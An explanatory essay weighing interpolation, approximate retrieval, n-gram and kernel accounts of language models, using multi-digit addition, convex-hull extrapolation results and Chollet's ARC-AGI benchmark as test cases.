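# Interpolation, approximate retrieval, n-gram and kernel models of what language models do

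## What deflationary models of language models claim

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on such networks, which now write software, solve competition mathematics and pass professional examinations. A deflationary model attributes this success to a process simpler than reasoning or understanding. Four families of deflationary models recur in the literature: interpolation between training examples, approximate retrieval of stored solutions, n-gram statistics (counts of which words follow which), and kernel regression, which builds an answer by weighting training examples by their similarity to the question.

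The dispute predates language models, and *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) begins with Descartes, who thought it inconceivable that a machine could arrange words to answer sensibly whatever anyone said in its presence. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine, since nicknamed Blockhead, that would do this without intelligence by searching a database of all possible exchanges and returning the matching reply. Millière and Buckner point out that language models are not Blockheads, since they have a bounded capacity to memorise and produce text that their training corpus does not contain, though they also reproduce some training passages verbatim. The more serious sceptical position is that they interpolate between memorised examples, and so succeed on whatever resembles their training data and become unreliable elsewhere.

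### From tokens to reasoning models

A language model handles text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. In pretraining, developers run the model over a corpus that often contains trillions of words, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the model's numerical weights so that the model gives more probability to the token that comes next in the text. After "To be or not to", a trained model should put most of its probability on "be". To generate text, the program picks a likely token, appends it and repeats.

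Pretraining yields a system that continues text plausibly but follows instructions badly. Developers then train it further on example conversations and on human rankings of its replies. For reasoning models, they add reinforcement learning, which rewards the network for right answers and teaches it to write long intermediate work before it answers. This changes what the system can compute as well as how it sounds, because some problems need more sequential steps than the network can carry out in producing a single token, and writing out intermediate work spreads those steps over many tokens.

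One deflationary argument is that because developers trained the network to predict tokens, predicting tokens is all it does, so it cannot reason. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy. The argument omits later training, and a training objective does not fully describe what the resulting system does. The four families are more interesting because each offers a specific account of how a model gets from training data to an answer.

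### One sum, four accounts

Someone who knows how to add completes the prompt "37 + 48 =" with 85 by combining digits and carrying, and the same steps work for numbers of any length. How would each of the four families explain a language model's answer of 85, and what would each predict for eight-digit sums that never occurred in training?

An n-gram model predicts the next token from counts of what followed the last n−1 tokens in a corpus. If each number and each sign is one token, the probability of 85 after "37 + 48 =" is the count of "37 + 48 = 85" divided by the count of "37 + 48 =". Only 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers exist, so a large corpus may well contain most of these sums. There are about 8.1 quadrillion ordered pairs of eight-digit numbers, and a corpus of some trillions of words can contain only a tiny fraction of them. When the exact context is missing, the model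 backs off, shortening the context until it finds one that occurs in the corpus. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) explains that GPT-5's tokenizer splits a run of digits into groups of three from the left, so in 48213907 + 31560248 the second number becomes 315, 602 and 48. Backoff might leave only "48 =", and the answer would then begin with whatever most often follows "48 =" in the corpus, regardless of the other digits. A language model that worked this way would get nearly all eight-digit sums wrong.

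Approximate retrieval is the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati's term for rebuilding a likely completion word by word from training data, without exact lookup. On this account, the model outputs 85 because the training text contains the sum, or similar sums, many times. Given an unseen eight-digit sum, it should produce a plausible-looking answer with wrong digits, and if the sum resembles a well-known one, the answer should be biased towards the well-known result. *Exploring Generalization Ability of Pretrained Language Models on Arithmetic and Logical Reasoning* (2021) reports that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, correctly added 12345678 and 87654321 to get 99999999. When the final 1 was removed from the second number, it still gave 99999999 instead of 21111110. The paper suggests that GPT-3 may have remembered the first sum from the internet. This is a guess based on one anecdote, but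 approximate retrieval would predict this kind of error.

Kernel regression is the easiest of the four to write down. A kernel K is a function that scores how similar two inputs are, and the prediction for a query x is a weighted average of the training answers yᵢ:

f(x) = Σ K(x, xᵢ) yᵢ / Σ K(x, xᵢ)

Suppose the training set lacks 37 + 48 but contains 36 + 48 = 84, 38 + 48 = 86, 37 + 47 = 84 and 37 + 49 = 86, all equally similar to the query. Averaging the four answers gives 85, which is correct. But a language model outputs tokens, and if the four neighbours vote for tokens, the vote splits between 84 and 86, with none for 85. On unseen eight-digit sums, the averaging version should typically get the leading digits about right and the last ones wrong, and the voting version should do worse. These results depend on the kernel, which measures similarity. A kernel that scored two sums as alike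 whenever they had the same total would give correct answers wherever the training set contained a sum with that total, but then the kernel would be doing the addition and the regression would explain very little.

Interpolation is the least precise of the four models. On this view, 37 + 48 lies among sums in the network's training data, and the network gets 85 by interpolating between them. The term is imprecise because whether an unseen eight-digit sum also lies among them depends on how one represents the examples as points in space.

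### Three senses of "interpolation"

Interpolation in the hull sense means predicting at a point inside the convex hull of the training points, which is the set of all their weighted averages with non-negative weights that sum to one. Predicting outside the hull is extrapolation. Suppose each addition problem is a point whose coordinates are the two numbers to be added. The hull of 10 + 10, 10 + 99, 99 + 10 and 99 + 99 is then a square that contains every problem with two-digit numbers. If the numbers in training have at most seven digits, every problem with eight-digit numbers is extrapolation. Adding the four eight-digit corner cases to the training data makes all these problems interpolation, although hardly any of them has occurred in training. Because addition is linear, the weights that average the corners into a new problem also average their answers into the correct total, so a model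 that interpolated this way would add eight-digit numbers perfectly. This guarantee disappears if each digit has its own coordinate, because carrying makes the digits of the answer a non-linear function of the digits of the question. Some researchers also argue that when there are many coordinates, new points almost never fall inside the hull and all learning is extrapolation.

In the latent sense, a network interpolates by moving between training examples in its learned representation space. Distances there can differ greatly from distances between strings, so a query that is far from the training examples in one space can have close neighbours in the other. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a generalised helix, a curve that winds round as it advances. On a helix that turns once every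 ten numbers, 37 is next to 38 and also lines up with 47.

The interpolation regime is a separate concept that concerns only the training data. A model is in this regime when it fits its training data with zero error, like a curve that passes through every plotted point. For example, a lookup table of all two-digit sums is in the interpolation regime even though it cannot answer anything else.

Millière and Buckner define interpolation as prediction in regions that the training distribution supports well, under "an appropriate notion of similarity". They leave open whether similarity is measured in input space or in a learned space. A point can also lie inside the convex hull of the training data without being well supported. For example, if a training set held only two-digit and eight-digit sums, a five-digit sum could lie inside the hull with no training example near it.

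### Description, process and limit

People in this dispute often conflate whether a simple model describes a language model's outputs, whether it describes the process inside the network that produces them, and whether it sets a limit on what the system can do. A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the others.

*Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) distinguishes descriptive from explanatory approximations of a network's predictions. In a descriptive approximation, a rule that matches the network's prediction is picked from those available, after the fact and case by case. An explanatory approximation includes reasons for the match, so it can be used to predict in advance when and why a particular rule will match. Nguyen claims only the descriptive kind for his n-gram rules, which reproduce the top prediction at 79% of positions in a corpus of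 children's stories. This falls well short of an explanation, because picking the best of several hundred rules after seeing the network's prediction does not show how the network made it.

A formula can fit a model's behavior well without identifying the process behind it. In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave leading models of 2025 repetitive tasks of adjustable length N, such as integer addition, with tools switched off. If each step failed independently at a constant rate, accuracy would fall exponentially with N. In all 19 combinations of model and task, it fell faster than that, staying nearly perfect for short inputs and then collapsing around a characteristic length. The formula exp(−β₀Nα^(N−1)), in which β₀ is a basic error rate and α measures how errors accumulate, fits the curves well. Three other formulas fit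 about as well, and Hou and colleagues say the mechanism remains open. Bie and colleagues studied sums with exactly 15 borderline carries and found that assuming independent errors often gives a good description of where the first error falls. The two results can both hold if the error rate is roughly constant within a sum but rises with the length of the sum.

Finding out how a model reaches an answer requires examining its internal computations, and addition is among the better-studied cases. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by manipulating the two helices to produce a third, from which they read off the answer. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* reports that some layers mainly approximate the size of the total, while others mainly determine properties such as whether it is odd or even. According to Bie and colleagues' summary,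 *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) reports that several independent and individually flawed mechanisms contribute to the right answer. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports separate pathways for separate digit positions in four open models that score between 98.5% and 100% on simple additions. The studies differ in their models and methods, so their findings need not conflict. None of them describes models looking up whole sums, and only the last describes something close to the schoolbook method.

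Claims about limits need the most care. A child who has memorised the one-digit sums and can carry retrieves an answer at every step, yet can add numbers of any length, so retrieving each step does not by itself limit what the whole procedure can do. The architecture does not seem to prevent addition either. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, trained an accurate model for six-digit addition and worked out the algorithm inside it. A trained model that fails at a task may also succeed when used differently. When Hou and colleagues split a long task in quantum algebra into two parts and prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro on each separately, the length at which its accuracy fell to half rose from about 80 to 136. Bie and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro made far fewer addition errors when it could run code. A claim about a limit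 therefore needs to specify whether it applies to, for example, one network producing one token, the same network with room to write, or the network with tools.

### Saying in advance what will fail

Almost any success can be redescribed as interpolation in some space or retrieval of something similar, so a deflationary model has content only if it predicts in advance what the system will fail at. "It will do well on problems sufficiently like its training data" does not meet this standard unless someone defines "like" before seeing the results. The blogger shash42 argues in *Does "generalization" generalize?* that generalisation is a continuous spectrum and that "out of distribution" is a poor yes-or-no category. That seems right, and a deflationary model can also meet the standard by predicting how fast accuracy falls with distance from the training data, provided that it specifies how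 to measure that distance.

Early evidence already counted against exact lookup of whole sums. *A survey on GPT-3* (2022) reports that GPT-3, given a few worked examples, got 80.4% of three-digit additions right. Its developers had searched the training data for 2,000 such problems and found 17, or 0.8%, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). They searched for only two ways of writing a sum, so the true share was probably higher, but it would have to be about a hundred times higher for lookup to explain that accuracy. Accuracy fell to 25.5% at four digits and 9.3% at five, which fits approximate retrieval better than a learned general procedure. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) searched one model family's public post-training data, but not its pretraining data, for 98 test sums of each length. It found 76 of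 the two-digit sums, one four-digit sum (9999 + 1) and no six-digit sums.

Failure alone does not confirm a deflationary model. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, imagine a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but performs at chance on everyone else's. The natural inference is that the student memorised the answers or cheated. They call the same inference about language models the robustness strategy, though the thesis they criticise is the broader one that such systems have no mental states at all. The inference holds only if no equally good explanation of the failure is compatible with having the ability. A model may miscount the letters in "strawberry", for instance, only because it receives the word in chunks and has no direct access to its letters. Cognitive scientists call the underlying ability competence and what a system does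 on a given occasion performance.

So the kind of failure matters. Bie and colleagues tested six models from 2024 and 2025 on adding two numbers of up to 100 digits, with 100 problems at each length, and every model became unreliable as the numbers grew. Two kinds of error account for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. In one, the answer matches the sum with one number shifted a few places relative to the other. In the second, the model mishandles a carry where a column adds up to 9 or 10. GPT-5 was also more accurate when the length was a multiple of three, the size of its tokenizer's groups. Retrieval of whole sums predicts none of these patterns, and a model relying on it would get almost every twenty-digit problem wrong. The carrying errors fit more than one explanation. They look like slips in the schoolbook method, but a smooth approximation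 that has learned roughly when to carry would also go wrong at 9 and 10, which lie on either side of the threshold. Proponents of a kernel or latent-space account could therefore cite these errors as support if they had specified the kernel or the space beforehand.

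## Whether learning in high dimensions is always extrapolation

If a network answers by interpolating, the inputs it handles well should lie between its training examples. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, took "between" to mean inside the convex hull of the training set. They argued that on any dataset with more than about 100 dimensions, a new sample almost surely falls outside that hull. They concluded that the networks in use at the time were extrapolating, and that extrapolation is not necessarily something to avoid, since some of these networks outperformed people. They treated this claim as separate from the interpolation regime.

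Others had made the same point before. Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, used the same hull definition of extrapolation and noted that data of high intrinsic dimension require it even when the test and training data come from the same source. They credited the observation to a 2009 work by Hastie and colleagues. Yousefzadeh (2022), in *Over-parameterization*, cites his own earlier study, which he dates to 2020, in which all the test images fell outside the hull of the training images. Balestriero and colleagues added a much more sweeping title, simulations and a collection of theorems.

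A linear-programming solver can check in polynomial time whether a new point is inside the hull. Barbiero, Squillero and Tonda (2020), in *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning*, frame the check as a search for a weighted average of the training points that equals the new point. This avoids constructing the hull itself, which would be far harder.

The number of dimensions matters because a point is outside the hull if it goes further than every training point in any one direction. A line has only two directions, so with N training points from the same source, a new point is outside only if it is the new minimum or maximum. The probability of that is 2/(N+1), or one in 500 with 999 training points. In 100 dimensions, there are infinitely many directions in which the new point could be extreme. Krueger and colleagues give the related reason that the volume of a high-dimensional object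 concentrates near its boundary. In a 100-dimensional ball, about 63% of the volume lies in the outermost 1% of the radius.

### How many training points would be enough

Balestriero and colleagues begin with points spread uniformly through a d-dimensional ball. According to their Theorem 1, as d grows, the probability that a new point falls inside the hull of N training points goes to 0 if N is below 2^(d/2)/d and to 1 if N is above it. For d = 100, this threshold is 2^50/100, or about ten trillion points. They used about a million ImageNet photographs for training. But developers train language models on trillions of words, so ten trillion is not obviously out of reach, and it matters whether the theorem is right.

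The half about too little data is right, but the converse is wrong as printed, and a short argument shows why. Take a ball of radius 1 centred at the origin, and suppose a point z lies in the hull of x₁, …, x_N, so that z = Σ wᵢxᵢ with non-negative weights that sum to one. Taking the dot product of both sides with z gives

z·z = Σ wᵢ (xᵢ·z)

The right-hand side is an average of the numbers xᵢ·z, so at least one of them is as large as z·z. This means z lies in the smaller ball whose diameter runs from the origin to that xᵢ. The smaller ball has radius at most 1/2, so its volume is at most 1/2^d of the large ball's. N such balls cover the hull, so the hull fills at most N/2^d of the large ball. With d = 100 and ten trillion points, a new point has less than one chance in 10^16 of landing inside the hull.

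The figure 2^(d/2) seems to belong to a different question. Balestriero and colleagues credit Theorem 1 to Bárány and Füredi (1988) and describe it as the proof of a conjecture by Buchta. Buchta's theorem, printed alongside it, is about whether random points are in convex position, meaning that none lies in the hull of the others. The 1988 result appears to concern this too. The threshold is lower because any of the N points could fall inside the hull of the others. By the bound above, the expected number of such points is at most N²/2^d, which stays small until N gets close to 2^(d/2). When N is larger than that, some point in the sample may be inside the hull of the rest, but any particular new point is still almost certain to be outside.

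Frieze, Pegden and Tkocz (2020), in *Random Volumes in d-dimensional Polytopes*, collect results on how many sample points are needed before a new point is likely to fall inside their convex hull. For the ball, Pivovarov proved that the number is roughly d^(d/2), which is 10^100 for d = 100. For the cube, Dyer, Füredi and McDiarmid proved that it is about 2.14^d, or some 10^33. These are limits for large d, so the figures for d = 100 are only rough. *A note on volume thresholds for random polytopes* (2020) extends the lower bound to all log-concave distributions on convex bodies, a broad family that includes the uniform distribution on any convex shape, and shows that they all need at least exponentially many points. The mistake in Theorem 1 therefore does not weaken the case that Balestriero and colleagues were making, since interpolation in the hull sense is much rarer than they claimed.

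### Curves, flat subspaces and photographs

Photographs occupy a thin, curved region of the space of all possible pixel values rather than filling a ball. Balestriero and colleagues used simulated data to test whether the number of training points needed for interpolation depends only on the few dimensions of such a region, estimating each probability from 500,000 trials. They concluded that it depends on d*, the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains all the data. When they confined a Gaussian cloud to a flat four-dimensional subspace and added dimensions around it, the number needed did not change. When they placed the data on a one-dimensional curve that bent through all the available dimensions, the number rose with each dimension added, even though a single coordinate fixes a position along the curve.

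Interpolation can be impossible on a curve, even though a curve is one-dimensional. No point on a circle is an average of other points on it, so a new point is always outside the convex hull of the training points, however many there are. Krueger and colleagues use the same example. On a straight line, almost every new point is inside the hull of a large sample, even if the line is in a million-dimensional space.

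The number of training points needed does not depend on d* alone. The circle has a d* of only 2, yet no finite sample is ever enough. Other curves can need far fewer points than the exponential requirement implies. Balestriero and colleagues describe their curve as a walk around a simplex, the many-dimensional relative of the triangle. If such a walk keeps to the straight edges, a new point is inside the hull as soon as there are training points on both sides of it on the same edge. The number of training points needed then grows in proportion to the number of edges, far slower than exponentially. The exponential requirement holds for clouds that spread out in every direction, but for curves the number needed depends on the shape.

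Balestriero and colleagues measured how often test images fall inside the convex hull of the training images in three standard collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR (small colour pictures) and ImageNet. They cut patches of increasing size from the centre of each image, and separately shrank whole images to various sizes. In both cases, the share inside the hull fell roughly exponentially as the number of dimensions grew, and became negligible long before the full image size.

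Balestriero and colleagues then tested whether interpolation returns inside a trained network. ResNet18, an image-recognition network, turns each image into 512 numbers before it assigns a label. They picked 10, 20 or 30 of these numbers at random and measured the share of test images inside the hull. For comparison, they did the same for a network with untrained weights and for a random linear projection of the images. The shares for ImageNet, with about a million training images and 100,000 test images, were as follows.

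| How the images were represented | 10 dimensions | 20 dimensions | 30 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random linear projection | 81% | 48% | 22% |
| ResNet18, untrained | 91% | 30% | 3% |
| ResNet18, pretrained on ImageNet | 90% | 26% | 1% |

Testing only 30 of the 512 dimensions can overstate the share of images inside the hull but not understate it. If a weighted average of the training points equals the new point, the two match in every coordinate, and they still match after some coordinates are dropped. A point inside the hull in 512 dimensions is therefore inside it in every selection of 30. The converse fails, because weights that work for 30 coordinates may not work for the other 482. So the 1% is an upper limit, up to sampling error, on the share of ImageNet test images inside the hull in the full representation. The same reasoning applies to the cropped and shrunken images, since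 cropping and averaging pixels are both linear operations.

The limit is looser for handwritten digits. In the pretrained network, 14% of test images were still inside the hull at 30 dimensions, though the share varied widely between random selections. But Yousefzadeh reports that test images lie outside the hull in a learned feature space of only 64 dimensions, well below the 100 in Balestriero and colleagues' main claim.

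Non-linear maps carry no such guarantee. Balestriero and colleagues used eight popular techniques to draw all the corners of a high-dimensional cube in two dimensions. No corner of the cube lies inside the hull of the others, but in the drawings many appeared to. They warn against trusting such pictures. Their critics reply that a network learns a non-linear change of coordinates, so interpolation happens on the learned manifold. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* concludes that both accounts are probably right.

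### Every new sentence is outside the hull

None of these experiments used text. *How Large Language Models (LLMs) Extrapolate* (2025) still applies the conclusion to the language models behind chatbots, and objects only to the impression that extrapolation must be banal if everything is extrapolation. The claim is true of text in its simplest numerical form, but for a reason that makes it mostly uninteresting.

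The simplest way to turn text into numbers is one-hot encoding, which gives each position in the text one coordinate for every token in the vocabulary. The coordinate for the token that occurs there is 1, and the others are 0. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a six-token sentence becomes a point with 600,000 coordinates, six of which are 1. In this encoding, a sentence missing from the training data cannot be a weighted average of training sentences. The coordinate for its first token is 1, and an average of zeros and ones can equal 1 only if every sentence with a positive weight has a 1 there. Those sentences must therefore all begin with the same token as the new sentence. The same holds at every other position, so they would have to be identical to the new sentence, which would then be in the training data.

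Under this encoding, every possible sentence is thus a corner of a polytope, and no corner is an average of other corners. A sentence is therefore inside the hull of the training data only if it already appears there word for word. If the training data contain "The cat sat on the mat" and every variant of it except "The dog sat on the mat", the missing variant is still extrapolation. The argument doesn't depend on randomness or high dimension, and it works equally well for a language with two words.

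This is true for any model. An n-gram model that backs off to shorter contexts extrapolates on every new sentence, although it only looks up counts. A program that finds the training sentence with the most words in common and copies what came next also extrapolates. If extrapolation in this sense were evidence of reasoning, it would be evidence that these programs reason too. Proponents of the n-gram and retrieval accounts can therefore accept all of Balestriero and colleagues' argument and still hold those accounts.

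Whether a point lies inside the hull also depends on the encoding. As a pair of numbers, 37 + 48 lies inside the hull of the other two-digit problems, but it falls outside when each token has its own coordinates. Language models begin by converting each one-hot vector into a shorter list of learned numbers. This conversion is a linear map, so like the selection of 30 coordinates, it can move a point into the hull but never out of it. The number of new sentences it moves into the hull depends on the model, and the image experiments don't measure it.

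*Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) proposes a finer division that does separate some cases of interest in text. It reserves "extrapolation" for points outside the convex hull but inside the affine hull, the flat subspace whose dimension Balestriero and colleagues call d*. Points outside both count as hyperpolation. Weights in an affine hull must still sum to one but may be negative. Suppose a model has seen "red square", "blue square" and "red circle". In one-hot coordinates,

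blue circle = blue square + red circle − red square

so "blue circle" is extrapolation. "Green circle" is hyperpolation if "green" never occurred in that position, because its coordinate is 0 in all the training data and no combination of zeros gives 1. This roughly matches the difference between recombining familiar parts and meeting a new part. It is still a crude tool, since it treats "green" as equally foreign whether or not the model has read about green things in thousands of other positions.

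### Near and far outside the hull

The hull result rules out one deflationary model, in which a network finds the weights that average its training inputs into the new input, then averages the training answers with the same weights. Such a predictor has no answer for a point outside the hull, but networks correctly classify images that are nearly all outside it. Yousefzadeh adds that a sufficiently flexible model can behave in infinitely many different ways outside the hull while its behaviour inside stays almost unchanged. Fitting the training data well therefore does not determine what a network does with test images, and he argues that much depends on the details of training.

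Hull membership also loses most of its value as a predictor of success if almost every test image is outside the hull, because the images a network gets right are then outside it along with those it gets wrong. Balestriero and colleagues draw this conclusion themselves, and call for geometrical definitions that align better with generalisation.

In lower dimensions, the hull may still be informative. Barbiero and colleagues analysed 109 classification datasets with between 2 and 3,758 features, and concluded that separating test points inside the hull from those outside it helps assess how well a model generalises. They also noted that when there are more dimensions than training points, the hull has zero volume and the distinction becomes useless. In addition, they found that a point just outside the hull but close to known examples can be easier to predict than a point inside it in a sparse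 region.

That last observation is why "always extrapolates" does not imply "generalises far from its data". Hull membership is a yes-or-no property and does not measure distance. If one corner pixel is black in all the training photographs, a test photograph in which it is faintly grey is outside the hull, however familiar the rest is. The test images in these experiments also came from the same collections as the training images, so a network that does well on them has shown that it can handle more images of the same kind, which the sceptics already granted. Yousefzadeh himself calls the extent of extrapolation in image classification "significant yet limited".

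Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, compared how well membership in the convex hull of the training data and distance from that data predict a network's accuracy. He trained small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and compressed the activity of their last hidden layer from 128 numbers to 16, a size at which about half of the test images fell inside the hull. He then fitted a statistical model that predicted whether the network had classified an image correctly, using the image's membership, its distance to the nearest training image and the interaction of the two. Distance was the main predictor, and networks were more likely to classify an image correctly the closer it was to the training data. Membership had no reliable effect across networks and datasets. The weakest networks, simple ones trained on CIFAR-10, departed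 from this pattern under some measures of distance.

Bonnasse-Gahot takes this as a sign that the networks interpolate, but his evidence supports a weaker claim. A badly written digit is likely to be both far from the other digits and hard for anyone to read, so a correlation between distance and error does not show that the distance causes the error. His networks were also small image classifiers, and language models might behave differently. Still, the comparison shows fairly clearly that distance is the better of the two predictors.

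Engineers who build learned models into optimisation problems have also questioned whether the convex hull is the right limit. An optimiser searches for the input with the best predicted outcome, which may lie far from the data, where the prediction can be badly wrong, so engineers restrict the search to a region near the training points. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (Zhu and Burer, 2025) cites Balestriero and colleagues as a reason to think that the convex hull of those points may be too strict a limit in high dimensions. It describes a remedy by Maragno and colleagues, who enlarge the hull by a chosen radius ε so that the solution can lie slightly outside it. Zhu and Burer's own method keeps a hull but adds the predicted outputs as extra coordinates, and in their tests it routinely gave smaller prediction errors than the existing alternatives. The hull remains useful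 here because the optimiser's search tends to select inputs where the model is too optimistic, whereas ordinary test data are not selected that way.

For text, *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026) defines extrapolation by distance from the training distribution instead of by a convex hull. It considers all the models of a given class that match the training distribution perfectly on the sequences this distribution can produce, and defines uncertainty by how badly the worst of them could do on a sequence at most δ away. At δ = 0 the uncertainty is zero, and this counts as interpolation. A class of models extrapolates well if the uncertainty stays small as δ grows. Whether it does depends on how one measures the distance between two texts. "The bridge is safe" and "The bridge is unsafe" differ by one word, and a model that treated them as near neighbours would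 get one of them badly wrong.

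## Interpolation in a learned representation space

If the training points lie on a circle, any new point on the circle is outside their convex hull but between two of them along the curve. François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, uses "interpolation" in this second sense, so his account and the hull result can both be true.

*Fundamentals of machine learning*, a chapter in the 2021 edition of Chollet's textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, explains the idea with handwritten digits. An MNIST image has 28 × 28 pixels, each with 256 possible shades, so there are 256^784 possible images. Very few of them look like digits. Those that do are connected, in that a series of small changes can turn one digit into another while nearly every image along the way still looks like a digit. Chollet calls this set of images a manifold, meaning a space that looks flat close up, as a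 short stretch of a curve looks straight. According to the manifold hypothesis, all natural data, in which Chollet includes natural language, lie on manifolds with far fewer dimensions than the space that encodes them.

A network then learns a smooth approximation of the manifold. It handles a new input by moving along the manifold between training inputs. This differs from averaging the inputs directly, since the average of two digits' pixels is usually not a digit. Chollet thinks this works mainly because of the data's structure. When he shuffles the labels of the MNIST images and trains a network on them, the network still fits its training data but never improves at labelling new images. Interpolation also needs dense sampling, meaning training examples that closely cover the whole manifold, especially near the boundaries between classes.

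### From prompt to output

In *How I think about LLM prompt engineering* (2023), Chollet extends this picture to language models. He starts with word2vec, a 2013 system from Google that gave each word a vector, placing words that occur together close to one another. Its developers noticed that they could do arithmetic with the vectors:

V(king) − V(man) + V(woman) ≈ V(queen)

Chollet argues that language models learn the same kind of space, but that their many layers can store far more complicated functions than adding a "gender vector". He calls these functions vector programs. They move points around the space non-linearly, and he estimates that a large model contains millions of them.

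Suppose a user asks for a poem rewritten in the style of Shakespeare. The model turns the prompt's tokens into vectors, and its layers repeatedly recombine them. Chollet treats the words "rewrite this in the style of" as a key to one location in a space of programs, and "Shakespeare" and the poem as the program's inputs. The model runs the program on these inputs to produce the new poem. Because this space is continuous, a prompt that begins "lyrically rephrase this text" leads to a nearby program that behaves slightly differently. Points between stored items also yield blends that nobody put there, some of them useful and others hallucinations.

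Chollet offers the database as one possible mental model. He supports it partly by arguing that self-attention, the operation in which a language model mixes information between tokens, builds each new vector by interpolating between earlier ones. In a single attention step, the output is Σ wⱼvⱼ, with non-negative weights wⱼ that sum to one, so it lies in the convex hull of the vectors vⱼ. The argument is weaker than it looks because those vectors come from the tokens in the prompt, so the formula doesn't show whether the model is interpolating between texts in its training data. Other layers also transform the result in non-linear ways.

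The word2vec example does not quite fit either. Its weights of 1, −1 and 1 put "queen" at the fourth corner of a parallelogram, outside the triangle formed by the other three words, so it counts as extrapolation from those words under the finer division of hulls in the previous section.

### What the account predicts

*Future of AI*, a chapter in the current edition of *Deep Learning with Python*, makes the account testable. Chollet argues that because a model's parameters are fixed after training, it can retrieve and blend the programs it has stored but cannot write a new one when a problem requires it. It should therefore succeed on tasks that its training data cover densely and fail on unfamiliar ones, however simple. He writes that success has "nothing to do with problem complexity, and everything to do with familiarity". He thinks a network would need tens of thousands of trial launches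 to learn to land a rocket on the moon, whereas people can work out the physics and succeed within a few.

Chollet also applies the account to arithmetic. He argues that smooth transformations are poorly suited to discrete steps such as carrying, so a network trained on sums guesses by interpolation and never becomes fully reliable. He says leading models are about 70% accurate when they can't run code. His claim about reliability is too strong in general, because Quirke, Neo and Barez trained a network that adds accurately. Chollet also concedes that a continuous function can contain a discrete program if it has enough parameters. A more defensible claim is that such programs are hard to learn from examples.

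Chollet's claim that language models are entirely incapable of composing functions has a similar problem. In one of his examples, a user asks for an explanation of how to sort a list in Python in the voice of a pirate. Chollet says the model retrieves the answer and then runs a style program on it, which looks like a simple case of composition. So the prediction has to be about how far models can recombine what they have stored, and Chollet built a benchmark that bears on this.

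### Puzzles that should defeat a database

Chollet created the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI, in 2018 and 2019. Each task gives three or four examples in which a hidden rule turns one grid into another. The solver has three tries to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every task has its own rule, so practice on other tasks should help little. The tasks require only basic knowledge that Chollet considers innate in people, so missing facts should not explain a failure. The tasks are easy for people, and Chollet expected his readers to score above 95%.

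The prediction did well for base models, which have had pretraining but no training in reasoning. Between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4.5 in 2025, developers scaled these models up by a factor of about 50,000, but their scores on the first version of ARC-AGI rose only from 0% to around 10%. The models' difficulty reading grids as strings of tokens may explain some of their failures.

In 2024 Chollet and Mike Knoop founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a yearly competition on the benchmark. Every top entry that year used test-time adaptation, in which a system keeps learning or searching while it works on a problem. Some entries adjusted the network's weights on the task's few examples, while others searched many candidate solutions or lines of reasoning for one that fitted the examples. That December, OpenAI previewed its reasoning model o3, which scored 76% at about $200 per task and 88%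 at over $20,000 per task.

This changed Chollet's view of what systems built on language models could do. In February 2024 he had written that language models work "via memorization and interpolation" (quoted in Willison, 2024). *On the Dwarkesh Chollet podcast and the cruxes of scaling* describes him as sceptical that scaling or language models alone would solve ARC, though he called the question empirical. After o3, he wrote that an AI model had shown signs of genuine fluid intelligence for the first time.

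Chollet argues that the base network still interpolates and that search supplies the recombination it lacks. He treats o3's chain of thought as a program that the system writes in ordinary language and carries out for the task at hand. In comments reproduced in the forum thread *Francois Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, he said that o3 confirmed the power of program search guided by learned intuition. He also noted that it relied on chains of thought that human experts had written and labelled. The cost bothered him too, and he compared the results to cracking a code with a supercomputer.

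The network and the search are hard to separate this sharply, because the network writes every token of the chain of thought. If each token comes from interpolation, a long series of them can produce a program that was not in the store. "It only interpolates" would then describe each step without limiting what the whole procedure can do, as with the child who adds from memorised one-digit sums. OpenAI had also trained o3 with reinforcement learning, so some of the improvement may come from changes to its weights.

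### Coverage or generality

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format but used tasks that were harder to solve by exhaustive search. People took an average of five minutes per task. ARC Prize reported a best score of 3.0% in May 2025 and 92.5% in July 2026. Chollet's textbook gives o3 a higher early score, in the low double digits, but the increase is still large.

Chollet thinks much of it came from better coverage. In a 2026 article reposted in the forum thread *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*, he said he believed OpenAI had spent "tens of millions" on computing in 2025 to train models specifically for ARC-AGI-2, using the public puzzles to generate more training data. He called this "preemptive brute forcing". *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report, similarly concludes that the reasoning of leading systems is still limited by what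 their knowledge covers, and that this has produced new forms of benchmark contamination.

If Chollet is right, developers turned ARC-AGI-2 into a densely covered task, and his account predicts high scores. But unless someone measures coverage separately, the account risks explaining any result, because low scores can be attributed to sparse coverage and high scores to dense coverage. Changing the format is a cruder test, since practice on generated grid puzzles should help much less with a different kind of problem.

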